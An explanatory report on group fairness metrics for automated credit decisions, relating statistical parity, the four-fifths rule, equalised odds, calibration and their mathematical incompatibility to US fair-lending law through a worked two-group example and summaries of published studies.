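# Group fairness metrics and their limits as compliance tools for automated credit decisions

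## How automated credit decisions work and what discrimination law asks of them

An automated credit decision is a decision to grant, refuse or price a loan that a lender's software makes from data about the applicant, with little or no human judgement. According to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022), loan officers in the 1950s and 1960s still judged each applicant themselves, and lenders did not widely use the statistical methods that existed for estimating credit risk. US law has forbidden discrimination in lending for about fifty years. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports that lenders have relied on algorithms for most of that time to decide who gets credit and on what terms.

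An algorithm can discriminate, and a lender will rarely notice by looking at one application at a time. Lenders therefore use group fairness metrics, which compare averages for two groups of applicants. For example, they may compare the share of women and the share of men whom the lender approves, or the share of approved borrowers in each group who go on to repay. The value of these metrics as evidence depends on how the software reached its decisions and on exactly what the law forbids.

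### From application to answer

When a woman applies online for a three-year personal loan of $10,000, the lender uses the information on her form, chiefly her income and the amount she wants, and pulls her file from a credit bureau, a company that records how people have handled past debts. Some lenders add less conventional data, such as the educational data that Kumar and colleagues mention the online lender Upstart using in its model. The form will probably not ask for her race or religion, because Regulation B, the federal regulation on credit discrimination, generally forbids lenders to ask, with mortgages as the main exception.

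A model then uses the data to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay. To build the model, the lender labels its past loans as repaid or defaulted and fits a formula that predicts the label from what the lender knew on the day of the application. The lender has to define "defaulted", for example as a default within a certain number of months. Kumar and colleagues treat that definition as a subjective choice that the lender has to defend if someone later challenges the model in court.

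If a lender estimates that an applicant has a 75% chance of repaying, whether she gets the loan depends on the cutoff, the lowest probability the lender will accept. One way to set the cutoff is at the point where a loan breaks even. If the lender gains G on a loan that is repaid and loses L on a default, its expected profit on an applicant with repayment probability p is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L / (G + L). With a gain of $1,000 and a loss of $4,000, the break-even point is 80%, and the lender turns her down. If a higher interest rate raises the gain to $2,000, the break-even point falls to about 67% and she gets the loan, assuming the higher rate doesn't make her less likely to repay. The cutoff therefore depends on the interest rate the lender charges.

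Other lenders don't have enough money to fund every profitable applicant. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) simulates a mortgage lender that ranks applicants by their likelihood of repayment and approves them from the top until it has lent $1 billion. Under a rule like this, whether an applicant is approved depends partly on who else applied.

*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that most fairness metrics can be computed only after a cutoff is set, so the result depends on both the model and the cutoff. A lender can therefore get a better or worse fairness result by moving the cutoff, without changing any of the model's estimates.

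A lender that approves a loan must still set its terms. The *Consumer Credit Card Market Report* (2025), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, describes how credit card issuers add a margin to a benchmark rate according to the customer's creditworthiness. A card at 28% might combine a benchmark of 7% with a margin of 21%. In 2024, among people who carried a balance on general-purpose cards, interest and fees came to 36% of balances for those with the lowest credit scores and 13% for those with the highest. Issuers can also consider competition, marketing costs and how sensitive their borrowers are to price when they set the margin. A lender could thus approve two groups equally often but charge one of them more, and a comparison of approvals alone would miss it.

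Some companies automate the whole process. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audits one of them, a US fintech platform that makes unsecured personal loans and automates both approval and pricing. The platform's records include the date of each application, the decision, the amount and annual rate of every loan under consideration, and all the risk variables used to estimate the risk of default. They do not include applicants' race, which the platform had to estimate.

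Since 1976, US creditors have had to send refused applicants an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The same duty covers certain unfavourable changes to existing credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that, under the official commentary on Regulation B, these reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The notice helps an applicant correct an error or improve her next application, but it does not help her find out whether men with similar records got the loan.

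### Notation and a worked example

The outcome, Y, is whether an applicant would repay the loan if given it, with Y = 1 for repayment and Y = 0 for default. The lender's decision, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Every applicant has a Y, but the lender observes it only for the people it lends to.

With these labels, a false positive is an applicant the lender approves who then defaults (Ŷ = 1, Y = 0). A false negative is an applicant the lender refuses who would have repaid (Ŷ = 0, Y = 1).

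Many papers on credit reverse the labels used here because their models predict default. In those papers, a positive is an applicant refused as a likely defaulter, and a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid. Kumar and colleagues, for example, describe false positives as "qualified applicants denied credit". Under the labels used here, the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves, while under the reversed labels it is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender refuses. A model can have equal rates across groups on one of these measures and very unequal rates on the other, so a claim that a lender has "equalised false positives" can't be interpreted without knowing which event counts as positive.

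A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids lenders to discriminate. A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who would repay the loan (Y = 1). This rate covers only people who apply to a particular lender for a particular product, so it may differ considerably from the rate in the wider population. Base rates often differ between groups. Kumar and colleagues list structural discrimination and differences in who chooses to apply among the possible reasons.

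The following example has two groups of 1,000 applicants each, with Group B as the protected group. An accurate score sorts everyone into three bands.

| Band | Share who repay | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group A: would default | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay | Group B: would default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 90% | 700 | 630 | 70 | 300 | 270 | 30 | Approve |
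| Middle | 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 400 | 240 | 160 | Approve |
| Bottom | 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 300 | 90 | 210 | Refuse |
| All | | 1,000 | 780 | 220 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | |

Group A's base rate is 78% and Group B's is 60%. Within each band the two groups repay at the same rate, so the score is equally reliable for both. The groups differ only in how many people fall into each band. The lender approves the top two bands, which results in 900 approvals in Group A and 700 in Group B. If it approved only the top band, the same scores would result in 700 approvals in Group A and 300 in Group B.

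The figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple. By the break-even formula, lending to people who repay 60% of the time makes sense only if a default costs the lender less than 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns, and few real loans are that profitable. The comparison between the groups does not depend on whether the figures are realistic.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Two federal statutes prohibit discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other housing-related credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Regulation B implements, covers all credit, to businesses as well as consumers. Congress passed ECOA after hearing, among other things, that lenders required single women to find a male co-signer for a mortgage, and the original *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1974) prohibited discrimination based only on sex and marital status.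 Amendments in 1976 extended it, and the current text, on the Department of Justice's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* page, also lists race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Fair Housing Act adds disability and familial status (having children under 18, for example), and mortgage lenders must comply with both statutes. ECOA applies to "any aspect of a credit transaction", so it covers pricing, credit limits and debt collection as well as approval.

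Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic or a stand-in for it. Ten US federal agencies, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), agreed on a common account of it in the *Policy Statement on Discrimination in Lending* (1994). The statement's plainest example is a credit card with a limit of $750 for applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for those over 30. An unexplained difference in treatment is enough, without proof that the lender was prejudiced. A familiar example of a stand-in is redlining, where a lender refuses mortgages in a neighbourhood because of the race of the people who live there.

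Much of the 1994 statement concerns human discretion, such as a loan officer who helps a white couple correct their credit report but rejects a minority couple with the same problem. A fully automated lender gives two applicants with identical data identical answers, so the concern shifts to whether the model uses a protected characteristic or a proxy for one. Proxies can be hard to detect, because variables that look harmless individually may reveal race when a model combines them.

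Disparate impact is a neutral practice that harms a protected group disproportionately and lacks sufficient business justification. It requires no intention to discriminate. The agencies' example is a lender that makes no home loans under $60,000. The rule applies to everybody, but it may shut out far more minority applicants, because of their incomes or the value of the houses where they live. The classic test has three steps:

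1. A specific practice causes a disparity. The claimant has to show this with facts, usually statistics, and a general impression will not do. The choice of comparison matters a great deal here. According to Kumar and colleagues, courts generally expect claimants to compare approval rates among *qualified* applicants, which in the notation above means something close to those with Y = 1.
2. The lender shows a business justification. Cost and profitability can count, but the agencies insist that the justification be "manifest" and not hypothetical.
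3. Even a justified practice is unlawful if there is a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), another model or policy that serves the lender's purpose comparably well with a smaller group gap. In court it is usually the claimant who has to point to one that the lender declined to use.

The agencies illustrate the last step with a lender that assesses applicants on gross income and counts a dollar of untaxed income the same as a dollar of taxed income, although the untaxed dollar is worth more. This hurts elderly and disabled applicants, who are more likely to live on untaxed benefits. The lender could assess everyone's ability to pay at least as well by adjusting untaxed income upwards, so it would probably lose a discrimination claim.

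The test comes from employment law, where the Supreme Court developed it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975). It entered Regulation B in 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The CFPB removed it from the regulation effective July 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that civil rights and community groups are fighting the change in federal court.

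In the worked example, the lender applies one score and one cutoff to everybody, so there is no disparate treatment unless the score contains a stand-in for group membership. A disparate impact claim could start from the difference in approvals, 900 in Group A against 700 in Group B. The lender would answer that 70% of applicants in the bottom band default in both groups. The claim would then depend on whether another model could identify more of the 90 people in Group B's bottom band who would have repaid, without approving too many of the 210 who would not. The approval totals do not show whether such a model exists.

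Lenders came to monitor group averages mainly because their regulators did. In the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Policy Statement on Fair Mortgage Lending Practices* (1992), bank regulators expressed concern that approval rates differed between white and minority mortgage applicants. Mortgage lenders already had to publish data on their loans, and the 1994 statement explained how the agencies would interpret such data. A gap alone proves nothing, since the figures omit factors like credit history, but it is a "red flag" that can bring closer scrutiny. Statistics can also help to prove disparate treatment if the analysis accounts for legitimate reasons for a difference, and the FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* describe their use in examinations as routine. Financial regulators can examine a lender whether or not they suspect anything, while the authorities that enforce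 employment discrimination law mostly wait for a complaint. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators, and found that people inside lenders worried much more about these examinations than about lawsuits. "We go through fair lending exams all the time," one lawyer told them. The examinations also influenced which groups lenders tested for. According to one engineer, firms tested credit models mostly for race and sex, and had little interest in other protected groups as long as the regulators seemed satisfied.

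## What the group metrics measure

The approval gaps that bank examiners look for are the easiest group metrics to compute, since a lender needs only its own decisions and each applicant's group. Other metrics require applicants' scores or a record of who repaid, and they can lead to quite different conclusions about the same lender. The worked example has enough information to compute all of them.

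### Approval rates

Statistical parity holds when the lender approves the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is the probability that a member of Group A is approved. In the example, the approval rate is 90% for Group A and 70% for Group B, so statistical parity fails by 20 percentage points.

The formula for statistical parity does not include repayment, so an auditor can check it without knowing who would have repaid. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted statistical parity.

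The same omission leads to two objections, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) takes from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists. First, a lender can satisfy statistical parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. In the example, it could raise Group B's approval rate to 90% by approving 200 of the 300 people in the bottom band at random, and about 140 of those 200 would default. Something similar can happen without bad intentions if the lender has little data on one of the groups. Second, statistical parity rules out perfect decisions whenever base rates differ. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would approve 78% of Group A and 60% of Group B, missing parity by 18 points.

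### The adverse impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) uses the same two approval rates but divides them, with the protected group on top:

AIR = P(Ŷ = 1 | B) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78

An adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 1 means equal approval rates across groups. The lender with perfect foresight would have an AIR of 0.77, slightly worse than the real lender's.

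People often compare the AIR with 0.8, a figure that comes from the four-fifths rule in hiring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice published the rule in August 1978 in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, and it is still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). If an employer selects people from one race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies will generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. The group with the highest rate need not be white or male applicants.

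The 80% rule has never been a lending standard. Kumar and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has given no guidance on how to demonstrate a disparate impact under ECOA, and they trace the 80% figure to employment cases. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, cite it as an example of the ad hoc rules people often use to decide whether two groups' results are close enough. The rule's standing is now weak even in employment. According to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding its employee selection guidelines in December 2026.

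For a lender that applies the rule anyway, a few decisions can change the result. The lender in the example would reach exactly 0.8 by approving 20 more people in Group B, or by refusing 25 more people in Group A, which would help nobody in Group B. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 97% of another, its AIR is 0.98, well above 0.8, but it refuses the second group three times as often as the first.

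### Comparing scores

Approval rates change whenever the lender moves its cutoff, and average scores do not. The standardised mean difference (SMD) is the gap between the groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely scores vary:

SMD = (mean score of B − mean score of A) / standard deviation of scores

If each applicant's score is their estimated probability of repayment, the averages in the example are 0.60 for Group B and 0.78 for Group A. The standard deviation across all 2,000 applicants is about 0.234, so Group B's average is about 0.77 standard deviations below Group A's (SMD = −0.18 / 0.234 ≈ −0.77). Some analysts divide by the typical spread within each group instead, which gives −0.83 here, so a reader needs to know which version the lender used. Under a rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8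 large, but the rule has no legal force.

Kumar and colleagues note that the SMD, unlike the four-fifths rule, has precedents in credit. It also works for outcomes that aren't yes-or-no, such as interest rates and credit limits. If a lender charges Group A 18% on average and Group B 20%, and rates have a standard deviation of five points, the SMD is 0.4. Here a positive SMD means Group B is worse off, because its rates are higher.

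An SMD near zero does not guarantee similar approval rates. If everyone in one group scores 0.6, while half of another group scores 0.9 and the other half 0.3, both groups average 0.6 and the SMD is zero. But a lender with a cutoff of 0.7 would approve nobody from the first group and half of the second.

### Statistical and practical significance

A lender that treats everybody alike will still see some gap in approval rates between groups, because the people who apply in any given month vary by chance. A gap is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one at least that large, which by convention means less than 5% of the time.

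The usual way to check whether chance could explain a gap in approval rates is a chi-squared test. The lender in the example approves 80% of applicants overall, so if group made no difference, we would expect 800 approvals and 200 refusals in each group. Each actual count differs from the expected count by 100. The test squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results, which gives 12.5 + 12.5 + 50 + 50 = 125. A total above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

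Whether a gap in approval rates is statistically significant depends heavily on the number of applicants. With only 20 people in each group, 18 approvals against 14 give an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.78, but the chi-squared statistic is 2.5 and the gap could well be due to chance. With a million people in each group, approval rates of 90.0% and 89.8% give an AIR of 0.998 and a statistic of about 22, which is highly significant.

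Practical significance, unlike statistical significance, is about whether the gap is big enough to matter. The AIR, the gap in points and the SMD all measure size, but none accounts for chance. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers could face a finding of adverse impact even above the 80% line if the difference was both statistically and practically significant. A small lender that looks only at the AIR may react to random variation, and a very large lender that looks only at significance tests will find a significant gap in almost every comparison.

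### Comparing similar applicants

A raw gap in approvals may reflect differences between the groups in income or credit history. Conditional statistical parity allows for this by comparing only applicants who share certain characteristics:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A, X = x) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B, X = x), for every value x

X is whatever the analyst chooses to hold constant. Hurlin and colleagues suggest choosing the variables that matter most for creditworthiness, so that each value of X forms a class of people with similar risk. Alternatively, a clustering algorithm can sort applicants into classes, so the analyst does not have to pick the important variables in advance.

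In the example, if X is the band, the gap disappears because the lender gives everyone in a band the same answer. If the analyst cannot distinguish the middle band from the bottom one, a gap returns. Among people in those two bands, the lender approves 200 of 300 in Group A (67%) and 400 of 700 in Group B (57%).

If the test holds the lender's own score constant, any lender that applies one cutoff to everybody will pass, even if race went into the score. The test is meaningful only if the factors held constant, X, are ones the analyst has independent reasons to think legitimate. Kumar and colleagues stress that calling a factor legitimate is already a judgement about the world.

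Conditional statistical parity can disadvantage the protected group. Hurlin and colleagues give the example of car insurance, where women have fewer severe accidents than men with the same driving history and other observable features. If the insurer must charge both the same price, women pay more than their risk warrants.

### Equalised odds and equal opportunity

Another way to allow for differences between the groups is to compare people who would have the same outcome. Equalised odds, also called separation, requires that the lender approve would-be repayers at the same rate in both groups, and would-be defaulters at the same rate in both groups:

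P(Ŷ = 1 | A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B, Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0

The lender approves 750 of the 780 applicants in Group A who would repay (96.2%) and 510 of the 600 in Group B (85%). It therefore refuses 3.8% of these applicants in Group A and 15% in Group B, so an applicant who would repay is nearly four times as likely to be refused in Group B. Among applicants who would default, the lender approves 150 of 220 in Group A (68.2%) and 190 of 400 in Group B (47.5%). Equalised odds requires equal approval rates across the groups in both comparisons, and the example fails by 11 percentage points in the first and 21 in the second.

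Equal opportunity is the half of equalized odds that requires equal approval rates across groups for applicants who would repay. Hardt and colleagues propose it as a weaker condition for cases where one outcome is clearly the desirable one. It allows approval rates for would-be defaulters to differ across groups. Hurlin and colleagues call the other half, equal approval rates among would-be defaulters, predictive equality.

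The main argument for this family of metrics is that perfect decisions always satisfy them. A lender with perfect foresight would approve every repayer and no defaulters in each group. Equalised odds therefore becomes easier to meet as a lender's predictions improve, which is not true of statistical parity. But useless decisions can satisfy these metrics too. A lender that approved 80% of applicants by lottery would approve 80% of repayers and 80% of defaulters in each group. Equalised odds measures whether error rates are equal across groups, so a lender also has to check how high those rates are.

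A lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes, so to compute equalised odds it would have to estimate how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

### Predictive parity and calibration

Predictive parity requires equal repayment rates among the people whom the lender approves:

P(Y = 1 | A, Ŷ = 1) = P(Y = 1 | B, Ŷ = 1)

The lender can compute the repayment rate among approved borrowers from its own loan book once the loans have run long enough. In the example, 750 of the 900 approved borrowers in Group A (83.3%) and 510 of the 700 in Group B (72.9%) repay.

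This gap runs in the opposite direction from the equal opportunity gap. The lender might seem too lenient with Group B because its loans to that group default more often (27% against 17%), or too strict because it rejects a larger share of Group B's good borrowers. Both differences come from the same decisions, made with one score and one cutoff.

Calibration within groups concerns the score itself. It requires that applicants with the same score repay at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. If S is the score, then

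P(Y = 1 | A, S = s) = P(Y = 1 | B, S = s), for every score s

The example satisfies this exactly, since the two groups repay at the same rate within each band.

Hardt and colleagues explain that a calibrated score can produce different repayment rates among each group's approved borrowers because the mix of scores differs between groups. In Group A, 700 of the 900 approved borrowers come from the top band. In Group B, only 300 of the 700 do, and the other 400, from the middle band, lower that group's average repayment rate.

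So this lender, with a calibrated score and one cutoff for everyone, fails statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. The size of each failure depends on the cutoff. The table gives the results for the cutoff in the example and for a stricter one, at which the lender approves only the top band.

| Metric | Top two bands: A | Top two bands: B | Top band only: A | Top band only: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
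| Approval rate | 90% | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| AIR | | 0.78 | | 0.43 |
| Approval rate among would-be repayers | 96.2% | 85.0% | 80.8% | 45.0% |
| Approval rate among would-be defaulters | 68.2% | 47.5% | 31.8% | 7.5% |
| Repayment rate among approved | 83.3% | 72.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| SMD of scores | | −0.77 | | −0.77 |

With the stricter cutoff, the lender achieves predictive parity because every approved borrower now has the same score. The gap between the groups widens on every other metric that depends on the cutoff. A lender that reported only repayment rates among its borrowers could present the change as an improvement. When base rates differ, some conflict between the metrics is mathematically unavoidable, no matter how good the model is.

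Hurlin and colleagues, like Kumar and colleagues, observe that ordinary model-building tends to produce at least rough calibration, because a model trained to predict repayment uses whatever information it has. Hurlin and colleagues therefore do not regard calibration as a demanding fairness condition. They and many others call this property "sufficiency", a word they sometimes also use for predictive parity. Scores can be calibrated even if the lender ignores everyone's finances. Suppose it gave each member of Group A a score of 0.78 and each member of Group B a score of 0.60, matching the groups' base rates of repayment. The scores would be calibrated for both groups, but with a cutoff of 0.7 the lender would approve all of Group A and none of Group B, purely because of their group.

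### What the metrics cost on real credit scores

Hardt and colleagues calculated what a lender would lose by meeting these conditions on real credit scores. They used 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850 and which the paper treats as FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. They compared Asian, white, Hispanic and black people.

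A credit score of 620 was a common cutoff for loans on the best terms, and about 82% of people with that score did not default. The researchers assumed that the lender broke even at this score, which means a bad loan costs about 4.6 times what a good one earns. They then compared the highest profit the lender could make under each of five rules.

| Rule | How the lender sets cutoffs | Profit, as a share of the maximum |
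|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each race, at the score where 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cutoff for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | For each race, so that equal shares of non-defaulters qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two cutoffs for each race, with a lottery for people in between | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | For each race, so that equal shares of all applicants qualify | 69.8% |

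Among people who would not default, black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people under the race-blind rule, and more likely to qualify under statistical parity. Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit, compared with 30.2% for statistical parity.

Equalised odds was expensive for the lender because the scores predicted default better for white people than for any other group. To equalise approval rates among both defaulters and non-defaulters, the lender must in effect give up that advantage and classify every group as poorly as the one it predicts worst. Non-defaulters in all groups then find it slightly harder to get a loan. Hardt and colleagues defend such conditions partly because they give lenders an incentive to predict better. Under a race-blind rule, a small group whose members the lender cannot assess well gets fewer loans, and the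 lender has little reason to do anything about it. Under equal opportunity, the lender bears the cost of its poor predictions and can invest in better ones. How well this works depends on whether the lender can buy better data, which the case study could not test.

The profit figures are illustrations, not forecasts for lenders to use. The scores are more than twenty years old, and the analysis did not involve an actual lender or account for prices. The researchers counted a person as defaulting if they defaulted on at least one account, because this makes the difference between equalised odds and equal opportunity easier to see. By that definition, a person with a score of 620 had an 18% chance of default, but their chance of defaulting on any particular new loan was only about 2%. Four of the five rules set cutoffs by race, which a US lender could not do without committing disparate treatment.

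In the same paper, Hardt and colleagues warn about all metrics that use only the group, the score or decision, and the outcome. They construct two hypothetical situations. In the first, the score includes something like the language an applicant speaks at home, which helps to predict repayment only because it is related to the applicant's group. In the second, the score is based on something like income, which affects repayment directly. Most people would find the first score much more objectionable. The researchers choose the numbers so that the group, score and outcome data are identical in both situations, so no metric computed from those data can distinguish them. They conclude that a test based on such a metric cannot prove a score fair or unfair.

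### Formal tests on credit scoring models

Because every lender works with a sample of applicants, Hurlin and colleagues propose replacing fixed limits like 80% with a significance test for each metric. Each metric can be written as a statement that two things are unrelated within certain classes of people. For statistical parity, the two things are group and approval, and everyone is in one class. For equalised odds, they are also group and approval, but repayers and defaulters are separate classes. For calibration, they are group and repayment, and the classes are score bands. The researchers calculate a chi-squared statistic for each class and add up the results.

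In the worked example, this gives 125 for statistical parity, about 78 for equalised odds (53 from the repayers and 25 from the defaulters, against a 5% critical value of 5.99), and exactly zero for calibration across the three bands.

They tried the tests on the German Credit data, a set often used in research that covers 1,000 consumer loans to 310 women and 690 men. The default rate was 35% for women and 28% for men. They built six kinds of model, from a traditional logistic regression to a neural network, and tested each against six definitions of fairness, first with gender as an input and then without it.

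With gender included, the tests rejected fairness in 18 of the 36 combinations. All six models failed statistical parity and conditional statistical parity, but only one failed equal opportunity and only one failed calibration. Without gender, only the neural network failed any tests, those for statistical parity and conditional statistical parity. No other input was strongly related to both gender and default, so the neural network apparently combined several weakly related inputs into a stand-in for gender.

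The researchers also found that minor technical choices could change the test results. They built a second decision tree from the same data, again without gender, and changed only the range of settings that the software searched, such as how many levels the tree could have. Both trees could have come from a standard model-building process. The first passed all six tests, but the second was somewhat less accurate and failed four of them, including equal opportunity.

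Passing these tests is weaker evidence of fairness than it may seem. With 310 women and 690 men, and approval rates of around 75%, the gap has to reach about six percentage points before the test for statistical parity detects it, so a smaller real gap would usually go unnoticed. The researchers also built and tested the models on the same 1,000 loans, because splitting them would have left too few for the conditional tests. The small sample helps explain how one model could pass tests for several criteria that cannot all hold exactly when base rates differ. Hurlin and colleagues point out that the mathematical conflict concerns the true probabilities, which a sample only estimates.

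They repeated the exercise on a larger set of Taiwanese credit card customers from 2005, testing on 8,575 customers not used to build the models. Most models again passed. The neural network and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, failed statistical parity, and XGBoost also failed equal opportunity. With this many customers, a lack of data is a less likely explanation for the passes, and the researchers think gender had little to do with default in this population.

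### The legal questions behind the metrics

Kumar and colleagues compare the metrics with US credit law and find that none of them captures exactly what is lawful, though some correspond fairly well to particular steps in a legal argument.

Statistical parity, the AIR and the SMD are closest to the first step of a disparate impact claim. In credit, a raw comparison rarely settles even that step. Credit scores differ on average between racial groups, and as of 2022 nobody had won a disparate impact case against them. Kumar and colleagues attribute this partly to regulators' generous view of business necessity. They would take raw gaps more seriously when a lender uses unconventional data, because if such data predict repayment by reflecting a trait such as trustworthiness, there is no good reason to expect groups to differ, and a gap is harder to justify. Regulation B has dropped disparate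 impact since their paper was published, so this kind of evidence now matters mainly under other laws, including those of states that have kept the doctrine.

Equal opportunity most closely matches the courts' preference for comparing *qualified* applicants, but it defines "qualified" differently. A court would judge applicants by what the lender could know when they applied, while Y records what happened later. In the worked example, 10% of the top band default. Most lenders would call those people well qualified, but the metric doesn't count them as qualified.

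Conditional statistical parity resembles a test of whether a lender treated similar applicants alike, which is central to disparate treatment. The CFPB has used a version called the conditional marginal effect, which is the change in the chance of refusal associated with belonging to a protected group when legitimate credit characteristics are held constant. In the worked example, Group B applicants are 20 percentage points more likely to be refused overall, but no more likely within each band.

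Calibration and predictive parity have no obvious counterpart in disparate impact law, which is concerned with who gets credit and on what terms. They matter more for the lender's defence, because a lender that justifies its score as a measure of risk has a stronger case if the score predicts repayment equally well for each group. Kumar and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who describes a moral argument for this kind of metric, that everyone is entitled to the most accurate test available.

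Comparing approval rates among would-be defaulters fits discrimination law least well. The law mainly protects people whom a lender wrongly refuses, although a loan that someone can't repay may harm them more than a refusal would. *Fair Models in Credit* (Kim, Lessmann and colleagues, 2023), a study of small loans in Spain, similarly argues that the choice of metric should depend on how the decision affects people's lives.

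No single metric covers the last step of a disparate impact claim, which concerns less discriminatory alternatives. That step requires building a second model or policy, computing the same metric for both, and checking how much predictive accuracy or profit the lender would lose by switching.

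## Why the metrics cannot all be satisfied at once

The lender in the worked example has an accurate score and applies one cutoff to everybody, yet it fails statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. A better score would not let it pass all three, because the two groups have different base rates. The proof is mostly counting. It needs a group's base rate, p, and three other quantities:

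- The true positive rate (TPR) is the approval rate among applicants who would repay.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the approval rate among applicants who would default.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the repayment rate among approved applicants.

Equalised odds means that both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Predictive parity means that they have the same PPV.

### Equal approval rates and equal error rates

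Everyone the lender approves is either a future repayer or a future defaulter, so a group's approval rate has two parts:

approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

For Group A this is 0.78 × 0.962 + 0.22 × 0.682 = 0.75 + 0.15 = 90%. For Group B it is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.475 = 0.51 + 0.19 = 70%.

Now suppose the lender satisfies equalised odds, so that TPR and FPR are the same for both groups. Subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's leaves

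gap in approval rates = (p of A − p of B) × (TPR − FPR)

Statistical parity requires this gap to be zero, so one of the factors in the product must be zero. Either the base rates are equal, or TPR equals FPR, which means the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers and does no better than chance at identifying who will repay.

If Group B had Group A's error rates, the gap in approval rates would be 0.18 × 0.28, or about 5 percentage points. The gap grows as the lender gets better at telling repayers from defaulters, up to 18 points if it predicts every outcome correctly.

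Bargh and colleagues at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security published a proof of this kind in January 2026, illustrated with an invented bank. The bank receives 8,000 mortgage applications and selects some of them for full investigation. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. The researchers compare four selection rules.

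| Rule | Repayers selected: experienced | Repayers selected: young | Defaulters selected: experienced | Defaulters selected: young | All selected: experienced | All selected: young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 43% | 34% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 10% | 26% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 45% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 35% | 35% |

Rule A satisfies both statistical parity and equalised odds, but the bank could do equally well by choosing applications at random. Rule B satisfies equalised odds but not statistical parity. Rule C shows that statistical parity and equal opportunity can both be satisfied, but under it the bank selects young defaulters two and a half times as often as experienced defaulters. Under Rule D, the bank selects young repayers nearly twice as often as experienced repayers.

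Bargh and colleagues advise anyone who relies on statistical parity to examine the base rates first. They criticise guidance from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which recommends statistical parity for checking risk profiling and does not mention error rates. If base rates differ, equal approval rates can hide unequal error rates, and approval rates can differ even when error rates are equal.

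### Equal error rates and equal repayment rates

Counting repayers per defaulter is the easiest way to see why equalised odds and predictive parity conflict. Group A has 780 repayers and 220 defaulters, or 3.55 repayers for each defaulter. The lender approves 96.2% of these repayers and 68.2% of these defaulters, a ratio of 1.41. Approved borrowers therefore include 3.55 × 1.41 ≈ 5 repayers for each defaulter, which matches the count of 750 to 150.

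Group B starts with only 1.5 repayers per defaulter. If the lender approved repayers and defaulters in Group B at the same rates as in Group A, Group B's approved applicants would include 1.5 × 1.41 = 2.1 repayers per defaulter, a repayment rate of 68%, against 83% in Group A. Equal error rates multiply both groups' starting ratios by the same number, so if those ratios differ, the repayment rates among approved applicants must differ too.

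Rearranging the same relationship gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017) used in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

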